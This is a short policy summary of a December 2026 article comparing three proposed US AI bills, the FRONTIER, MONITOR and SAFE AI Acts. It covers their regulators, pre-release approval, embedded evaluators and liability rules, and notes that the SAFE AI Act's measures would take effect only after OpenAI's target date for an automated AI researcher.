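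*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement alone would not cover the months of internal use before release.

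The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, bears most directly on automated research. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.
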